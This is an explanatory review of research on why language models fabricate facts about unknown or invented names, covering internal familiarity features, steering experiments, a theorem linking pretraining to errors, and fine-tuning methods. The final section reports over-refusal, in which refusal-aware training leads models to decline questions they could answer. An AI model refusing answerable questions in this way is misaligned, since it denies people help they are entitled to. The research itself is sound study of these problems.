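An unknown-name feature's score is the share of unknown names that activate it minus the share of known names that do. A hypothetical feature active on 70% of unknown names and 5% of known ones would score 0.65. A feature might score well only on songs, so the researchers ranked features by their lowest score across the four kinds of name. The best ones were in the middle layers. The top unknown-name feature also responded to altered names, such as "Michael Joordan" and the Beatles song "Turquoise Submarine", while a matching known-name feature responded to "Michael Jordan" and "Yellow Submarine".

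To test whether such features affect replies, researchers can add extra amounts of a pattern to the model's list while it runs. This is *steering*, and the formula is short:

x(new) = x + αd

The number α sets the strength of the push. When Ferrando and colleagues turned up the unknown-name feature, the assistant version of Gemma 2 2B declined nearly all of 100 questions about unknown names. It also declined a question about a famous basketball player. Turning up the known-name feature reduced refusals only slightly overall, but it made the model invent facts about Wilson Brown, a nonexistent player it had otherwise declined to describe. Refusals fell sharply when the researchers altered the model so that no layer could write the unknown-name pattern. A larger Gemma model and Llama 3.1 8B showed similar but weaker effects.

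The features seem to affect how the model retrieves facts as well as whether it declines to answer. Attention heads are parts of a model that carry information from one token to another, and some carry facts about a name to the point where the answer begins. These heads drew less on unknown names than on known ones, and turning up the unknown-name feature weakened them even when the name was known.

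Ferrando and colleagues found both features in the base model, so pretraining had already produced a signal of familiarity that fine-tuning could later connect to refusals.

### Declining by default

In 2025 researchers at Anthropic traced the steps from a name to a reply in Claude 3.5 Haiku, one of the company's smaller models. When they asked which sport Michael Batkin plays, the model apologised and replied that it could find no record of a sports figure with that name. One group of features inside the model responded to the mention of sport and raised the probability of naming one. A stronger group, which the researchers labelled "can't answer", raised the probability of an apology.

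The "can't answer" features responded mainly to the format of the text, a conversation between a user and an assistant, and appeared to be active at the start of any such conversation. Features for unfamiliar names activated them further, and these too seemed to be on by default whenever a name appeared. When the question was about Michael Jordan, features for Jordan activated a set of "known answer" features, which suppressed the refusal, and the model answered "basketball".

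Familiar names switch off the model's default of declining to answer, while an unfamiliar name leaves it on. If the model answered by default instead, an unfamiliar name would have to trigger a refusal, and it is hard to see how it could when the model has learned nothing about that name.

Steering experiments supported much of this account. When the researchers turned up the "known answer" features during the question about Batkin, the model named a seemingly random sport, and once chess. When they turned them down for Jordan, it sometimes replied with words such as "Hypothetical". However, turning up the unfamiliar-name features was not enough to make the model decline to answer about Jordan, and most of the effects required steering far stronger than the model's normal activity. The researchers concluded that they had found only part of the mechanism.

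The default also depends on the conversation format. Haiku completed the plain sentence "Michael Batkin plays the sport of" with "pickleball". A forum post, *entity recognition feature steering in gemma 2 2b*, gives probabilities for the same test on Gemma. The most likely next word for Michael Jordan was "basketball", at 72.8%. For the unfamiliar name Batkin it was still a sport, "golf", but at only 12.1%.

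### Names that are only half familiar

If familiarity switches off the default, a familiar name could switch it off even when the model lacks the particular fact. The Anthropic researchers found an example when they asked Haiku for a paper by Andrej Karpathy, a well-known AI researcher. The model named a famous paper on image recognition that Karpathy did not write. When they asked for a paper by Josh Batson, a less well-known researcher, it declined.

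The "known answer" features were active for Karpathy, though less than for Jordan, and inactive for Batson. When the researchers suppressed these features strongly enough, the model declined to name a paper by Karpathy too. So the model seems to have made the mistake by treating knowledge of a person as knowledge of that person's publications.

Such mistakes are hard to detect from the model's internal activity as well as from its output. *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?* (2025) separates made-up answers that follow a learned association from those that don't. The first kind produces internal activity that largely overlaps with that of correct answers. The wrong answer about Karpathy probably belongs to this kind, since he is known for deep learning and the paper wrongly attributed to him is a landmark in that field. A detector that looks for signs of missing knowledge would find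 few, because the model is using real knowledge of a related fact.

This mechanism could explain why Fan and colleagues found more fabrication about obscure real works than about invented ones. Slight familiarity with a work may weaken the default without supplying an answer. Invented names made from real parts, such as a false species in a real genus, might weaken it in the same way. Both explanations are guesses, because nobody has traced the circuits for either kind of name.

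### Whether the normal signal is strong enough

The pattern Ferrando and colleagues added had about twice the magnitude of the list of numbers they added it to. Che and Li (2026), in *Does the Model Use the Feature?*, point out that an addition this large could set off processes that never run in ordinary use. A feature might then control refusals in an experiment but have little to do with them otherwise.

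They first confirmed the original result. Strong steering with the unknown-name feature raised the abstention rate on 400 questions about unknown names from 33% to 79%. They then set the same feature, only at the last token of the name, to a level near the top of its normal range. Abstention rose by 1.5 percentage points, which was not distinguishable from no change. When they set it to the much higher level reached by the original steering, abstention rose by 12 points.

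Che and Li next swapped the feature's value between matched questions, one about a known name and one about an unknown name. The model declined questions about unknown names 27.7 percentage points more often. If the feature caused this difference, copying its value from the unknown-name question into the known-name question should have made the model decline more often, and copying it the other way should have made the model decline less often. They also tried this with a broader signal, the average difference between the model's lists for known and unknown names.

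| Signal | Share of the gap that copying it in reproduced | Share of the gap that removing it eliminated |
|---|---|---|
| Unknown-name feature, Gemma 2 2B | 12% | 7% |
| Known-name feature, Gemma 2 2B | 5% | 20% |
| Average difference, Gemma 2 2B | 27% | 61% |
| Average difference, Llama 3.1 8B | 89% | 7% |

None of the four single-feature results differs significantly from zero. But in Llama, copying in the average difference reproduced about 40 of the 45 percentage points separating the two kinds of question. So a signal of normal strength can make a model decline, but a single dictionary feature captures little of that signal. Removing the signal from Llama had almost no effect, perhaps because other tokens or later layers carried the same information. All these edits changed one token at one layer, so they would miss anything the model stores elsewhere.

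A test with aliases gave a similar result for the known-name feature. Gemma's accuracy was 11.2 percentage points higher when a question used an item's common name, such as the video game *Battlefield Play4Free*, than when it used a rare alias, such as "BFP4F". Copying the model's whole list from one version of the question to the other recovered nearly all of this difference, but copying only the feature's value recovered none.

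In *Hallucination-Induction, Not Calibration*, Vicentino repeated the search on a larger and newer model, Qwen3.6-27B. One feature again separated known from unknown names fairly well, but steering with it did not make the model better at choosing when to decline. Switching off 200 features at once clearly made the model worse, raising wrong answers about known names from 62% to 77% and reducing correct answers from 8% to zero.

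### Detecting a name without declining

In *Perfect Detection, Failed Control*, Galeone, Ettorre and colleagues (2026) asked Gemma 2 2B about invented things such as the capital of Norlandia. A simple classifier that used the model's internal activity separated 50 invented names from 50 real ones without a mistake. The model still made up answers to roughly 70% of the questions about invented things.

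The classifier may have reached its perfect score by picking up on the form of the names, since ones like "Norlandia" look invented. But one attention head also separated obscure real things from famous ones almost perfectly, which is harder to explain by the form of the names. This result fits Jung and Gonen's finding that models treat rare and invented concepts alike. The signal seems to measure how familiar a thing is to the model, with invented things the least familiar.

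Galeone and colleagues then compared the pattern that marks a name as invented with the pattern that makes the model decline. The angle between them was about 83 degrees, close to a right angle, so pushing the model along one pattern barely moves it along the other. Adding one version of the detection pattern even reduced refusals. Another version cut fabrication from about 70% to 40%.

Galeone and colleagues acknowledge that the angle does not determine how a model will behave. The angle was almost as wide in Llama 3.2 1B, yet that model declined every question about an invented thing in a small test, so the information must have travelled by some other route. A blog post on the larger Llama 3.1 8B, *abstention geometry knowledge and behaviour are dissociable*, likewise reports that the model represents whether a question has an answer separately from its tendency to abstain.

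Gemma could use this information with some help. On a harder set of questions, it declined 40% of those with obviously invented names and only 13% of those with plausible ones, such as a question about who signed the "Treaty of Valmora". Adding a blend of the detection and refusal patterns raised these rates to 73% and 60%, with one false alarm among 55 questions about real things. The exact rates are uncertain because each group had only 30 invented items, but the improvement on plausible names is too large to be due to chance.

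Refusals can also come from cues that have little to do with the name. In *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models*, Kazei (2026) asked Qwen3-1.7B, a small model, 784 factual questions, and it declined 147. All 147 were about events after the model's knowledge cutoff, and nearly all the questions about such events mentioned a year. The model declined no questions about 153 obscure earlier facts, although it got two-thirds of them wrong. Recent dates seem to have prompted the refusals.

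Kazei also steered the model towards declining. On questions the model had answered wrongly, every reply then opened like a refusal, typically with "As", but only about a third went on to refuse, and the rest gave an answer. Starting the reply with the same words, without steering, produced refusals just as often. Steering in the opposite direction turned most refusals into made-up answers but left correct answers unchanged. The pattern therefore controls how a reply opens and is separate from the model's knowledge.

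Kazei found no single feature for making things up and suggests that a model fabricates through its ordinary process of answering, but without a fact to use. Ardoin, Cai and Wunder, in *Where Confabulation Lives*, found patterns connected with fabrication about unknown things and changed a model's behaviour by steering with them. These findings are compatible if the patterns work by making a refusal more or less likely. Given Che and Li's results, though, steering alone cannot show what a model does in normal use.

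### Stars and chief executives

Models make up some kinds of fact more readily than others, and Lu and colleagues built SyntHal to study why. It covers 15 *relations*, each linking a subject to an answer, such as a star to its constellation or a company to its chief executive. For each relation, they wrote 200 questions about invented subjects and counted any specific answer as a fabrication.

They suspected that fabrication is easiest when a single rule turns the model's representation of any subject into its representation of the answer. They tested for a simple kind of rule, an *affine map*:

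ô = W_r s + b_r

s is the list of numbers for the subject, from a middle layer of the model, and ô is the predicted list for the answer, from a late layer. The rule multiplies s by a grid of numbers, W_r, and then adds another list, b_r. Each relation r has its own rule. Lu and colleagues fitted the rules to three-quarters of a set of real pairs and tested them on the remaining quarter.

Their measure of success uses the cosine between two lists, which is 1 if the lists point in the same direction and 0 if they are at right angles:

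Δcos = average of [cos(ô, o) − cos(s, o)]

The list o is the model's actual representation of the correct answer. The score is the improvement from applying the rule over leaving the subject's list unchanged. *Relational linearity* is how well one such rule fits a relation, and a high Δcos means the relation is highly linear.

For example, with lists of only two numbers, let s be (2, 1) and o be (1, 5). Suppose W_r halves the first number and leaves the second alone, and b_r adds 3 to the second. Then ô is (1, 4). The cosine between ô and o is about 0.999, the cosine between s and o is about 0.614, and the improvement is 0.385.

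The constellation relation scored 0.92 and the chief executive relation 0.62. This difference may affect how a model answers questions about invented names. The formula gives a result for any s, including one for a star that does not exist, and the result is likely to fall somewhere among the constellations, so the model can easily produce "Scorpius". No general rule leads from a company to its chief executive, so the model has to have learned who was appointed. If it has not, it is less likely to produce a name and more likely to refuse, though one model still named "Golan Vekstein" as chief executive of the invented Dalete Systems.

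Across the 15 relations, higher linearity went with more fabrication in all four of the main models.

| Model | Correlation (r) between Δcos and fabrication | Average fabrication rate |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 7B | 0.66 | 63.5% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.58 | 20.5% |
| Mistral 7B | 0.84 | 48.0% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.60 | 87.1% |

Linearity statistically accounts for between about a third (Llama) and 70% (Mistral) of the variation in fabrication rates between relations, based on the squares of these correlations. The fabrication rates depend on an instruction to answer in a single short phrase. Without it, Llama made up almost nothing, so there was no variation to explain.

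A rival explanation is that linear relations have fewer possible answers. There are only 88 constellations, so a model can guess one far more easily than it can guess a chief executive. Lu and colleagues adjusted for several measures of how varied the real answers are. Linearity still predicted fabrication in most analyses, but the link was no longer statistically significant when they adjusted for the effective number of different answers. The two explanations are therefore hard to separate, and both may be partly right.

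Of the 13,960 wrong answers models gave about real subjects, 81% were still the right kind of thing, such as a real country in reply to a question about a country. This share was higher for more linear relations, on which models also gave more correct answers. The structure that helps a model learn which constellation a real star belongs to may also lead it to supply a constellation for Bolo-03459.

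Lu and colleagues are cautious about how far this finding extends. They compared relations, with 15 points for each model, and did not alter a model's internal rule to see whether fabrication changed. They fitted the rules to real subjects and did not check whether those rules predict the specific answers models give about invented subjects. Most of the models were small, with 7 or 8 billion parameters, but the correlation also appeared in two larger Mistral models, at 0.90 in the 24-billion-parameter model and 0.58 in the 123-billion-parameter model.

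### A gate and a generator

These accounts are compatible if two processes compete to determine how a reply starts. One favours declining when the subject is unfamiliar. The other produces the kind of answer the question asks for, whether or not the model has the relevant fact. Batkin's name is unfamiliar, so the model declines. Karpathy's name is familiar, so the first process doesn't favour declining and the second supplies a plausible paper. Bolo-03459 should also register as unfamiliar, but the model produces constellation names so easily that it can give one instead of declining.

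In SyntHal, how often a model declines depends on what the question asks, which a gate alone would not explain because it responds only to the name. Abstention also rises as names become less familiar, and a generator alone would not explain that. Li and Shi found that most models replied "unknown" about groups of people whom few models recognised, and almost none did so about people whom every model recognised. In the models that wrote a biography for every name, the gate is either missing or too weak to affect the reply.

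The competition may also explain why models do better when asked directly whether something exists. "No" is an ordinary answer to such a question, so a signal that the name is unfamiliar can influence the reply without having to override the generator. This probably doesn't hold for every model, since Gemma 2 2B leaned towards "yes" when Ferrando and colleagues asked whether it was sure it knew an unknown name.

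Che and Li's results suggest that the "gate" is spread over many features, and perhaps over several tokens and layers. On this account, the riskiest question would combine a half-familiar name with a highly linear relation, for example, which continent an invented landmark with a famous-sounding name is on. Neither Lu and colleagues nor the Anthropic researchers tested that combination.

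## What pretraining contributes

A base model continues text, so after the words "Michael Batkin was born on" it supplies a date. People who don't know when somebody was born usually write nothing about it. *Paper close reading*, a forum post about the theory described below, attributes made-up birthdays to pretraining text, where such sentences tend to end with something like "May 27th, 1971" rather than "I don't know".

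Plausible detail has the same origin. A model that has read thousands of plant descriptions has learned that a country and a habitat usually follow a two-part Latin name, even if it has never read about the plant being named.

Pretraining also penalizes a model for declining to answer. For each token, the training program computes a *loss*, the negative logarithm of the probability the model assigned to the token that came next, and adjusts the model to reduce it. Suppose the text gives the birthday of someone who did not appear in the model's earlier training data, and that the date is a single token. A model that spreads its probability evenly over 365 dates has a loss of −ln(1/365), or about 5.9. If it instead puts almost all its probability on "I don't know" and one millionth on the right date, its loss is about 13.8.

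### Judging statements and producing them

Kalai and colleagues proved in *Nature* in 2026 that this pressure leads to errors even if every sentence in the training text is true. Their proof compares producing valid statements with a simpler task, the *is-it-valid* problem, in which a classifier labels statements as valid or as errors. Half of the test statements are valid ones from the same source as the training text, and the other half are plausible errors picked at random.

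Any language model can act as this classifier, because it gives every statement a probability. The classifier labels a statement valid if its probability is above 1/|E|, where |E| is the number of possible errors. The theorem then relates the two tasks:

err ≥ 2 × err_iiv − |V|/|E| − δ

Here err is the share of the model's own output that is wrong, err_iiv is the share of statements it misclassifies, |V| is the number of valid statements, and δ measures a kind of miscalibration. When the last two terms are small, the model's error rate is at least about twice its misclassification rate.

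For example, an unfamiliar person's birthday has one right date and 364 wrong ones, and the model gives each date a probability of 1/365. That is just below the threshold of 1/364, so the classifier labels every date an error, including the right one. Half of the test examples are valid, and these are the only ones it mislabels, so err_iiv is 0.5. With δ at zero, the theorem gives a minimum error rate of 1 − 1/364, or 99.7%. The model's actual error rate is 364/365, which is also 99.7%.

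The term |V|/|E| accounts for lucky guesses. It is tiny for dates but equals 1 for a true-or-false question, so the formula gives no useful minimum there.

The statements that the classifier labels valid make up some share of the model's output and some share of the text it learned from, and δ is the difference between those shares. Pretraining tends to make δ small. If the model produced such statements too often or too rarely, scaling their probabilities down or up would reduce the loss, so training would normally do that. A small δ doesn't require any knowledge, since the model that spread its guesses evenly over the year had a δ of zero.

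A model can also avoid the theorem's minimum error rate by having a large δ. A model that answers "I don't know" to every birthday question never errs. If the training text always gives a date, this model's δ is 1, which lowers the minimum error rate to zero. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, the preprint of the *Nature* article, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) therefore call hallucinations inevitable only for base models. Their example of a system that avoids them combines a question-and-answer database with a calculator and responds "I don't know" to everything else.

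### Facts that appear once

A model can learn spelling because spelling follows patterns, but it can't infer a person's birthday from their name. In *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*, Kalai and Vempala (2023) linked errors about such arbitrary facts to the share of facts that appear exactly once in the training text. They considered only models that generate statements unprompted. The *Nature* article extends the result to questions and to models that can abstain.

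The argument uses an estimate that Alan Turing devised. Suppose a sample of text contains 1,000 birthday statements, and 200 of them are about people who appear only once. By Turing's method, the chance that the next statement will be about somebody new is about 20%. Having so many people appear only once suggests that the sample is far from covering everybody.

Kalai and colleagues say that if 20% of birthday facts appear exactly once in the training data, a base model should fabricate at least 20% of birthdays. The share that appear once is an estimate of how often the model will be asked about a person whose birthday it has never seen, and any date it gives for such a person will almost always be wrong. A model with a perfect memory would still correctly answer questions about the people who appeared once, and would fail on those who never appeared.

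The full version, which holds with a probability of at least 99%, is:

err ≥ sr − 2/|E| − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

The *singleton rate*, sr, is the share of the N training examples that give an answer found nowhere else in the training text. For birthdays, |E| is 364, so the second term subtracts about half a percentage point. The third term depends heavily on the amount of text. It subtracts another half point with a billion birthday statements, which leaves a minimum of about 18.9%, but 11.8 points with a million, which leaves 7.7%. The figure of "at least about 20%" therefore applies to very large samples and well-calibrated models.

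Country capitals appear many times in training data, so their singleton rate is near zero, and models rarely get them wrong. Other texts usually mention a book or article repeatedly, which should also keep the singleton rate low, yet models are notorious for inventing references. Kalai and colleagues suggest that a neural network stores titles less reliably than a database would. If so, the singleton bound does not explain these invented references.

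Miao and Kearns (2025), in *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration*, tested the relationship by training small, very simple models on 10,000 film records. These models choose each item based on the one before it. As the singleton rate rose from 0% to 100%, the share of generated records that were false rose from about 0% to about 50%. A false-record rate below 100% is consistent with the bound because miscalibration also rose.

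Miao and Kearns also fine-tuned four older language models on invented biographies. Repeating 5% of the examples ten times late in the smallest model's training made it less calibrated and cut fabrication by about 40%. In two GPT-2 models, which are closer in design to current chatbots, late repetition increased fabrication, while early repetition reduced it by 8–10%. The experiments support a link between one-off facts and fabrication, but Miao and Kearns used the theorem as a guide and did not check its inequality. None of the models learned these facts in pretraining. Kalai and Vempala reviewed the paper for the journal.

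### Adding "I don't know" to the training text

The theorem assumes that the training text contains no falsehoods, and it counts "I don't know" as a valid answer that the text may contain in any quantity. It therefore still applies if developers remove falsehoods from the text and add admissions of ignorance.

Suppose that 70% of the answers to birthday questions in the pretraining text are dates and 30% are "I don't know." A base model that matches this text will decline 30% of birthday questions about people it has never read about and invent a date for the other 70%. If developers add enough "I don't know" answers to raise their share to 60%, the model will still invent a date for 40%.

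Admissions of ignorance in pretraining text help only to a limited extent, because they record what the writer didn't know. A historian may write that nobody knows when a medieval abbot was born, while an obituary gives a retired postman's birthday, which the model may not have learned. To answer honestly, the model would have to decline whenever it had failed to learn the fact, and the text does not mark those cases.

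Pretraining produces some of the information a model would need to abstain. Ferrando and colleagues found features for familiar and unfamiliar names in a base model. But writers seldom say they don't know about such unfamiliar names, so a model that matches its training text will seldom refuse when it meets one.

### Names from outside the training text

The theorem applies to questions that come from the same distribution as the training text, which excludes questions about invented names. Its error rate weights each question by how often it occurs in that distribution. A question about an invented plant has a weight of zero, so two base models could have the same error rate even if one declined every such question and the other described every plant.

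The retired postman may be absent from the training text, but a text about him could have been in the sample, and the singleton rate estimates how often such people will come up. The rate does not cover a plant that a researcher made up last week, because no amount of further sampling from truthful text would produce a description of it.

Kalai and colleagues call the assumption of a shared distribution unrealistic and say that error rates may be even higher where it fails. For invented names, this is a conjecture. Fan and colleagues found that models fabricated less about invented works than about obscure real ones, although the models they tested had been trained further after pretraining.

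The theorem supports an indirect argument. If nothing distinguishes an invented person's name from that of a real person missing from the training text, a model has to treat the two alike. A calibrated base model will give dates for the missing real people, so it will also give dates for the invented ones. The premise is the weak point. It gets some support from Jung and Gonen's finding that models decline rare and invented concepts at related rates, but a name like "Norlandia" may look invented, and a model could respond to that. According to a summary of Vempala's talk *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025), the result shows that pretrained models must hallucinate about content they cannot classify as valid or invalid. That would cover many invented names, but only if models cannot tell them from real names missing from the training text.

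### Whether base models abstain

A base model can write "I don't know", since people sometimes do, but it is hard to tell whether the model is admitting ignorance or failing to follow the question. Naboulsi (2026), in *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?*, asked open models at several stages of training 900 questions about legal cases and research, a third of them about works that do not exist. The table shows how often the four base models gave at least one fabricated citation, across all 900 questions.

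| Base model | Question alone | Question plus a request for citations |
|---|---|---|
| OLMo-2-13B | 7.4% | 0.0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 17.0% | 7.2% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 23.0% | 0.2% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 47.8% | 71.7% |

The first three base models seldom cited anything, so their low figures are not necessarily a sign of caution, even though later versions of the same models fabricated far more. Across all the prompts, only 5% of OLMo's replies contained a citation, which Naboulsi attributes partly to base models not doing what the prompt asked. The scoring treats every reply without a citation as an abstention, so a rambling reply counts the same as "I know of no such case". Naboulsi could not explain why Qwen behaved differently. The results show that base models vary widely, but not that they recognise nonexistent works.

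### How well calibrated base models are

The early evidence came mostly from questions with a short list of possible answers. In 2022, Saurav Kadavath and colleagues reported good calibration on multiple-choice and true-or-false questions. A chart in OpenAI's 2023 GPT-4 report, reprinted in a preprint by Kalai and colleagues, showed that the base model's probabilities for the options A to D closely matched how often each was right. Questions about invented names differ from these because no option on the list is correct.

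In *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (2025), Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues extended the measurement to open-ended questions. They drew 50 answers to each question, grouped those with the same meaning, and took the largest group's share as the model's confidence. If 35 of the 50 answers mean "Paris", the confidence is 70%. In tests on trivia, difficult factual questions and mathematics, nearly all the base models were well calibrated when they answered directly, including some with fewer than a billion parameters. More accurate models were no better calibrated than less accurate ones. Base models were underconfident on mathematics when they wrote out their reasoning.

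Other measurements show worse calibration. *Selecting Open-Weight Language Models for Zero-Shot Intent Classification* (2026) reports an average gap between confidence and accuracy of about 40 percentage points for the base version of Llama-3.1-8B and 17 for the base version of Qwen2.5-7B. The models had to sort users' requests into categories, and the measure of confidence was rougher. Base models therefore seem to be well calibrated only on some tasks and by some measures.

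Nakkiran and colleagues' explanation covers only questions resembling the training data, and their test questions all had right answers. Their prompts also began with five worked examples, which probably encouraged the models to answer. The results are therefore weak evidence about how models respond to invented names.

The spread of a base model's answers may still be a sign that it is guessing. Gemma, for example, spread its guesses much more widely for Michael Batkin's sport than for Michael Jordan's. A user who sees only one reply can't see that spread, and "golf" for Batkin sounds as confident as "basketball" for Jordan.

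Even with that information, a well-calibrated model may not be able to identify which answers to withhold. A model with 75% confidence in every answer can be perfectly calibrated and still have no way to pick out the quarter that are wrong. *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward* (2026) simulated a model with calibration like that in Nakkiran and colleagues' results. To reduce its error rate from 25% to 5%, the simulated model had to discard 52% of its correct answers.

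### Objections to the theory

*Paper close reading*, which is based on only the abstract and introduction of the preprint, suggests that the link to classification may be trivial, since anyone can turn a model into a classifier by setting a threshold on its probabilities. The proof does work that way, and it is short, but it is useful because it connects fabrication to known causes of classification error. *Paper close reading* also expresses doubt that purely random facts are the reason models hallucinate. Kalai and colleagues discuss other causes as well, namely models that represent a problem badly, errors in the training text, and questions unlike those in training, which seem to include questions about invented names.

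*Innovation* (2026) points out that under the 2023 version of the theory, if a model learned from Wikipedia text, any statement absent from Wikipedia counts as a hallucination, even if it is true. The *Nature* article avoids this by working with a general set of errors. The distinction hardly matters for an invented name, because any specific claim about it is both absent from the source and false.

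Other researchers think the theory makes the problem look too easy to fix. *Stemming Hallucination in Language Models Using a Licensing Oracle* (2025) attributes the problem to the transformer, the network design behind most language models, because it has no mechanism for checking a claim against evidence. But Kalai and colleagues' argument applies to any system that closely fits the distribution of its training text, whether or not it is a transformer. The paper also cites a proof that no computable model can learn every computable function, so any model must get some questions wrong. That proof concerns models that have to answer, so it doesn't cover the database that says "I don't know" to everything outside its list. Still, the database is a poor substitute for a language model, and it doesn't show how to build a useful model that declines at the right times.

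Newer models' answers do not refute the theory either, because its theorem is about base models. The preprint opens with a model that gave three different wrong dates for Kalai's birthday, although the prompt asked for an answer only if it knew. *Paper close reading* reports that, on the same question, Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3 declined to give a date, while DeepSeek's model again gave wrong ones. All three had been trained further after the base-model stage, and in that later training developers can accept worse calibration in exchange for fewer errors.

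## What supervised fine-tuning contributes

In supervised fine-tuning, a model learns to imitate responses written by people or other models, which may contain facts it never learned. Training on a biography of an obscure chemist teaches the model what a good biography looks like, but also makes it more likely to write a full, confident biography for a name it doesn't recognise. If the response to the same prompt is "I don't know", the model becomes more likely to decline. Neither response shows whether the model knew of the chemist.

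The effect of supervised fine-tuning on abstention depends on which questions developers pair with answers and which with refusals. It also depends on whether the model learns to refuse when it lacks knowledge or in response to some other feature of the prompts.

### Training on facts the model did not know

Many researchers suspected that teaching a model unfamiliar facts during supervised fine-tuning would encourage it to make things up. Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024), in *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?*, tested this on PaLM 2-S, a Google base model, with questions such as where a place is or who founded a company. They first collected 170 answers per question from the model and counted a fact as unknown if none was right.

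The researchers then fine-tuned copies of the model on sets of examples that were the same size but had different shares of unknown facts. The copies learned the unknown facts much more slowly than the known ones. If training stopped at the best point, after 5 to 10 passes through the examples, the unknown facts did almost no harm, because the copies had learned few of them.

After 50 passes through the training data, the model had learned all the facts in it and did worse on other questions. A copy trained only on unknown facts answered 37.5% of the test questions correctly at the early stopping point and 25.8% at the end. Its accuracy on the facts that the base model had known best fell from 95.6% to 55.8%. The harm extended to seven kinds of question that were not in the training set. Gekhman and colleagues concluded that the model had probably learned to give answers that were not based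 on what it knew.

In *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It*, Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues (2026) reproduced the effect in newer models but found a different main cause. They taught a model which countries various invented places were in. Some had names made from real ones, such as "Bergadena" (Bergamo and Pasadena), and others had random codes, such as "Loc_fcfb46ee". If the model were simply learning to answer without knowledge, both kinds of name should do similar damage.

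Training a model on a million invented places with realistic names left its accuracy on facts it had known 39 percentage points below its peak. When random codes replaced the realistic names, the drop was never more than 4 points. Learning that the invented Bergadena is in Greece seems to disturb what the model has stored about similar names, so it may then put Milan in Greece too.

Both experiments therefore mostly measured forgetting. They are weak evidence about whether fine-tuning makes a model readier to describe something it has never encountered.

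### What a model falls back on

Kang, Wallace and colleagues (2024), in *Unfamiliar Finetuning Examples Control How Language Models Hallucinate*, addressed that question more directly. They proposed that when a model can't work out the right response to an unfamiliar training example, it can still reduce its training loss by learning what responses to unfamiliar examples tend to look like. It then falls back on this "blind guess" whenever a new question is unfamiliar:

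P_unf = the distribution P that minimises Σ L(P, sᵢ)

The sum covers the unfamiliar training examples, sᵢ is the response paired with example i, and L is the loss. In supervised fine-tuning, the best blind guess gives each response a probability equal to how often it occurs. Suppose 100 training questions are equally unfamiliar to the model, and 60 have the response "I don't know" while 40 have various names. If the model can't tell the questions apart, it minimises its loss by giving "I don't know" a probability of 60% on each of them.

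Kang and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 2 7B on multiple-choice questions. In one version, the correct answers to familiar training questions were spread evenly over A to D, while half the correct answers to unfamiliar ones were B and half were C. The less familiar a test question was, the closer the model came to splitting its probability evenly between B and C. In another version, the answers to the unfamiliar training questions were also spread evenly over all four letters, and the model moved towards an even split among the four as test questions became less familiar.

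They then trained a model on trivia questions, with "I don't know" as the response to every unfamiliar one. The model declined more often as test questions became less familiar. Another copy was trained on just as many "I don't know" responses, but attached to randomly chosen questions. It also learned to decline, but no more often on unfamiliar questions than on familiar ones.

So refusals in the training data teach a model when to decline only if they are paired with questions it can't answer. The experiment also suggests that the model can detect unfamiliarity well enough to learn this connection, which fits the evidence that base models have features for unknown names. However, the test questions came from the same collections as the training questions, so the experiment did not test whether the model could apply what it had learned to a new subject.

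### Labelling questions by what the model knows

*Refusal-aware* training fits the training examples to the particular model. In *R-Tuning* (2023), Zhang, Diao and colleagues had a model answer each training question once. They then added "I am sure" to the correct response if the model had answered correctly, and "I am unsure" if it had not. Another version replaced the responses to questions the model had answered wrongly with expressions of uncertainty.

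A single answer is a rough measure of what a model knows, because the model can guess correctly or miss something it usually gets right. Zhang and colleagues also tried asking each question ten times and treating the half of the questions with the most varied answers as uncertain. This generally worked at least as well and didn't require knowing the correct answers. *Purging the Gray Zone* (2026) bases the labels on the model's internal beliefs instead.

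Gekhman and colleagues took a training set that was half known and half unknown facts and replaced the answers to the unknown questions with "I don't know". At the early stopping point, the model trained on the original answers answered every test question and got 43.0% right. The model trained with the replacements answered 58.7% of the questions and got 61.8% of those right, or about 36% of the whole test. For every 100 questions, it gave about 35 fewer wrong answers and 7 fewer right ones.

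Longer responses are harder to label, because a model may be able to recall some of the facts in them and not others. In *Stick to What You Know*, Becker, Kemmler and colleagues (2026) split each training response into separate claims and tested whether the base model could recall them. Their method, Recall Rewrite, samples two answers to each of five questions about a claim. It keeps the claim if at least two questions produce a supporting answer and no more than two produce a contradicting one. Another model then rewrites the response to remove the claims that fail this test, or replaces it with a refusal if too little is left.

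They fine-tuned a small Qwen model on the results and asked it for biographies of 500 real people. It declined 252 times, compared with 4 after ordinary fine-tuning on the original responses. The share of its claims supported by the evidence rose from 36% to 56%, but the number of supported claims fell from 5,061 to 2,561. A simpler filter, which removed claims to which the base model assigned low probability, raised the supported share to 45% with only 3 refusals. Removing unfamiliar facts from the training data can reduce fabrication without teaching a model to decline.

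Almost all of Recall Rewrite's refusals were about people for whom the ordinary model had made things up. A high share would be expected even if the refusals were random, since nearly two-thirds of the ordinary model's claims in these biographies lacked support.

### How refusal training goes too far

Refusal-aware training often makes models decline questions they could have answered. Zhu, Ma and colleagues (2024), in *Utilize the Flow before Stepping into the Same River Twice*, cite an earlier experiment in which this training reduced a model's accuracy on the TriviaQA trivia questions from 45% to 29%.

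Very similar questions can get opposite labels in the fine-tuning data. A model might know the capital of one small country but not of its neighbour, so one question keeps its answer and the other gets "I don't know". If the model represents the two questions almost identically, it is likely to learn to refuse both.

The labels also go out of date during training, because fine-tuning can help a model use knowledge that it had but failed to produce. When Zhu and colleagues briefly trained Llama 3 8B on questions it already answered well, it also improved on 69% of the questions it had previously been likely to miss. Many of those would have been labeled "I don't know", so continuing to train on that label would teach the model to decline questions it could now answer.

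CRaFT, a refusal-aware training method, leaves out questions on which the model is improving and adds "I don't know" only where its answers are least certain. On a multiple-choice test, this reduced Llama 3's wrong answers from 21.6% with ordinary refusal-aware training to 9.6%, but correct answers also fell, from 63.9% to 53.3%. CRaFT scored better on a measure that combines the two, but it did not solve over-refusal. In both methods, four-fifths of the training examples had the response "I don't know", which may have encouraged the model to decline too often.

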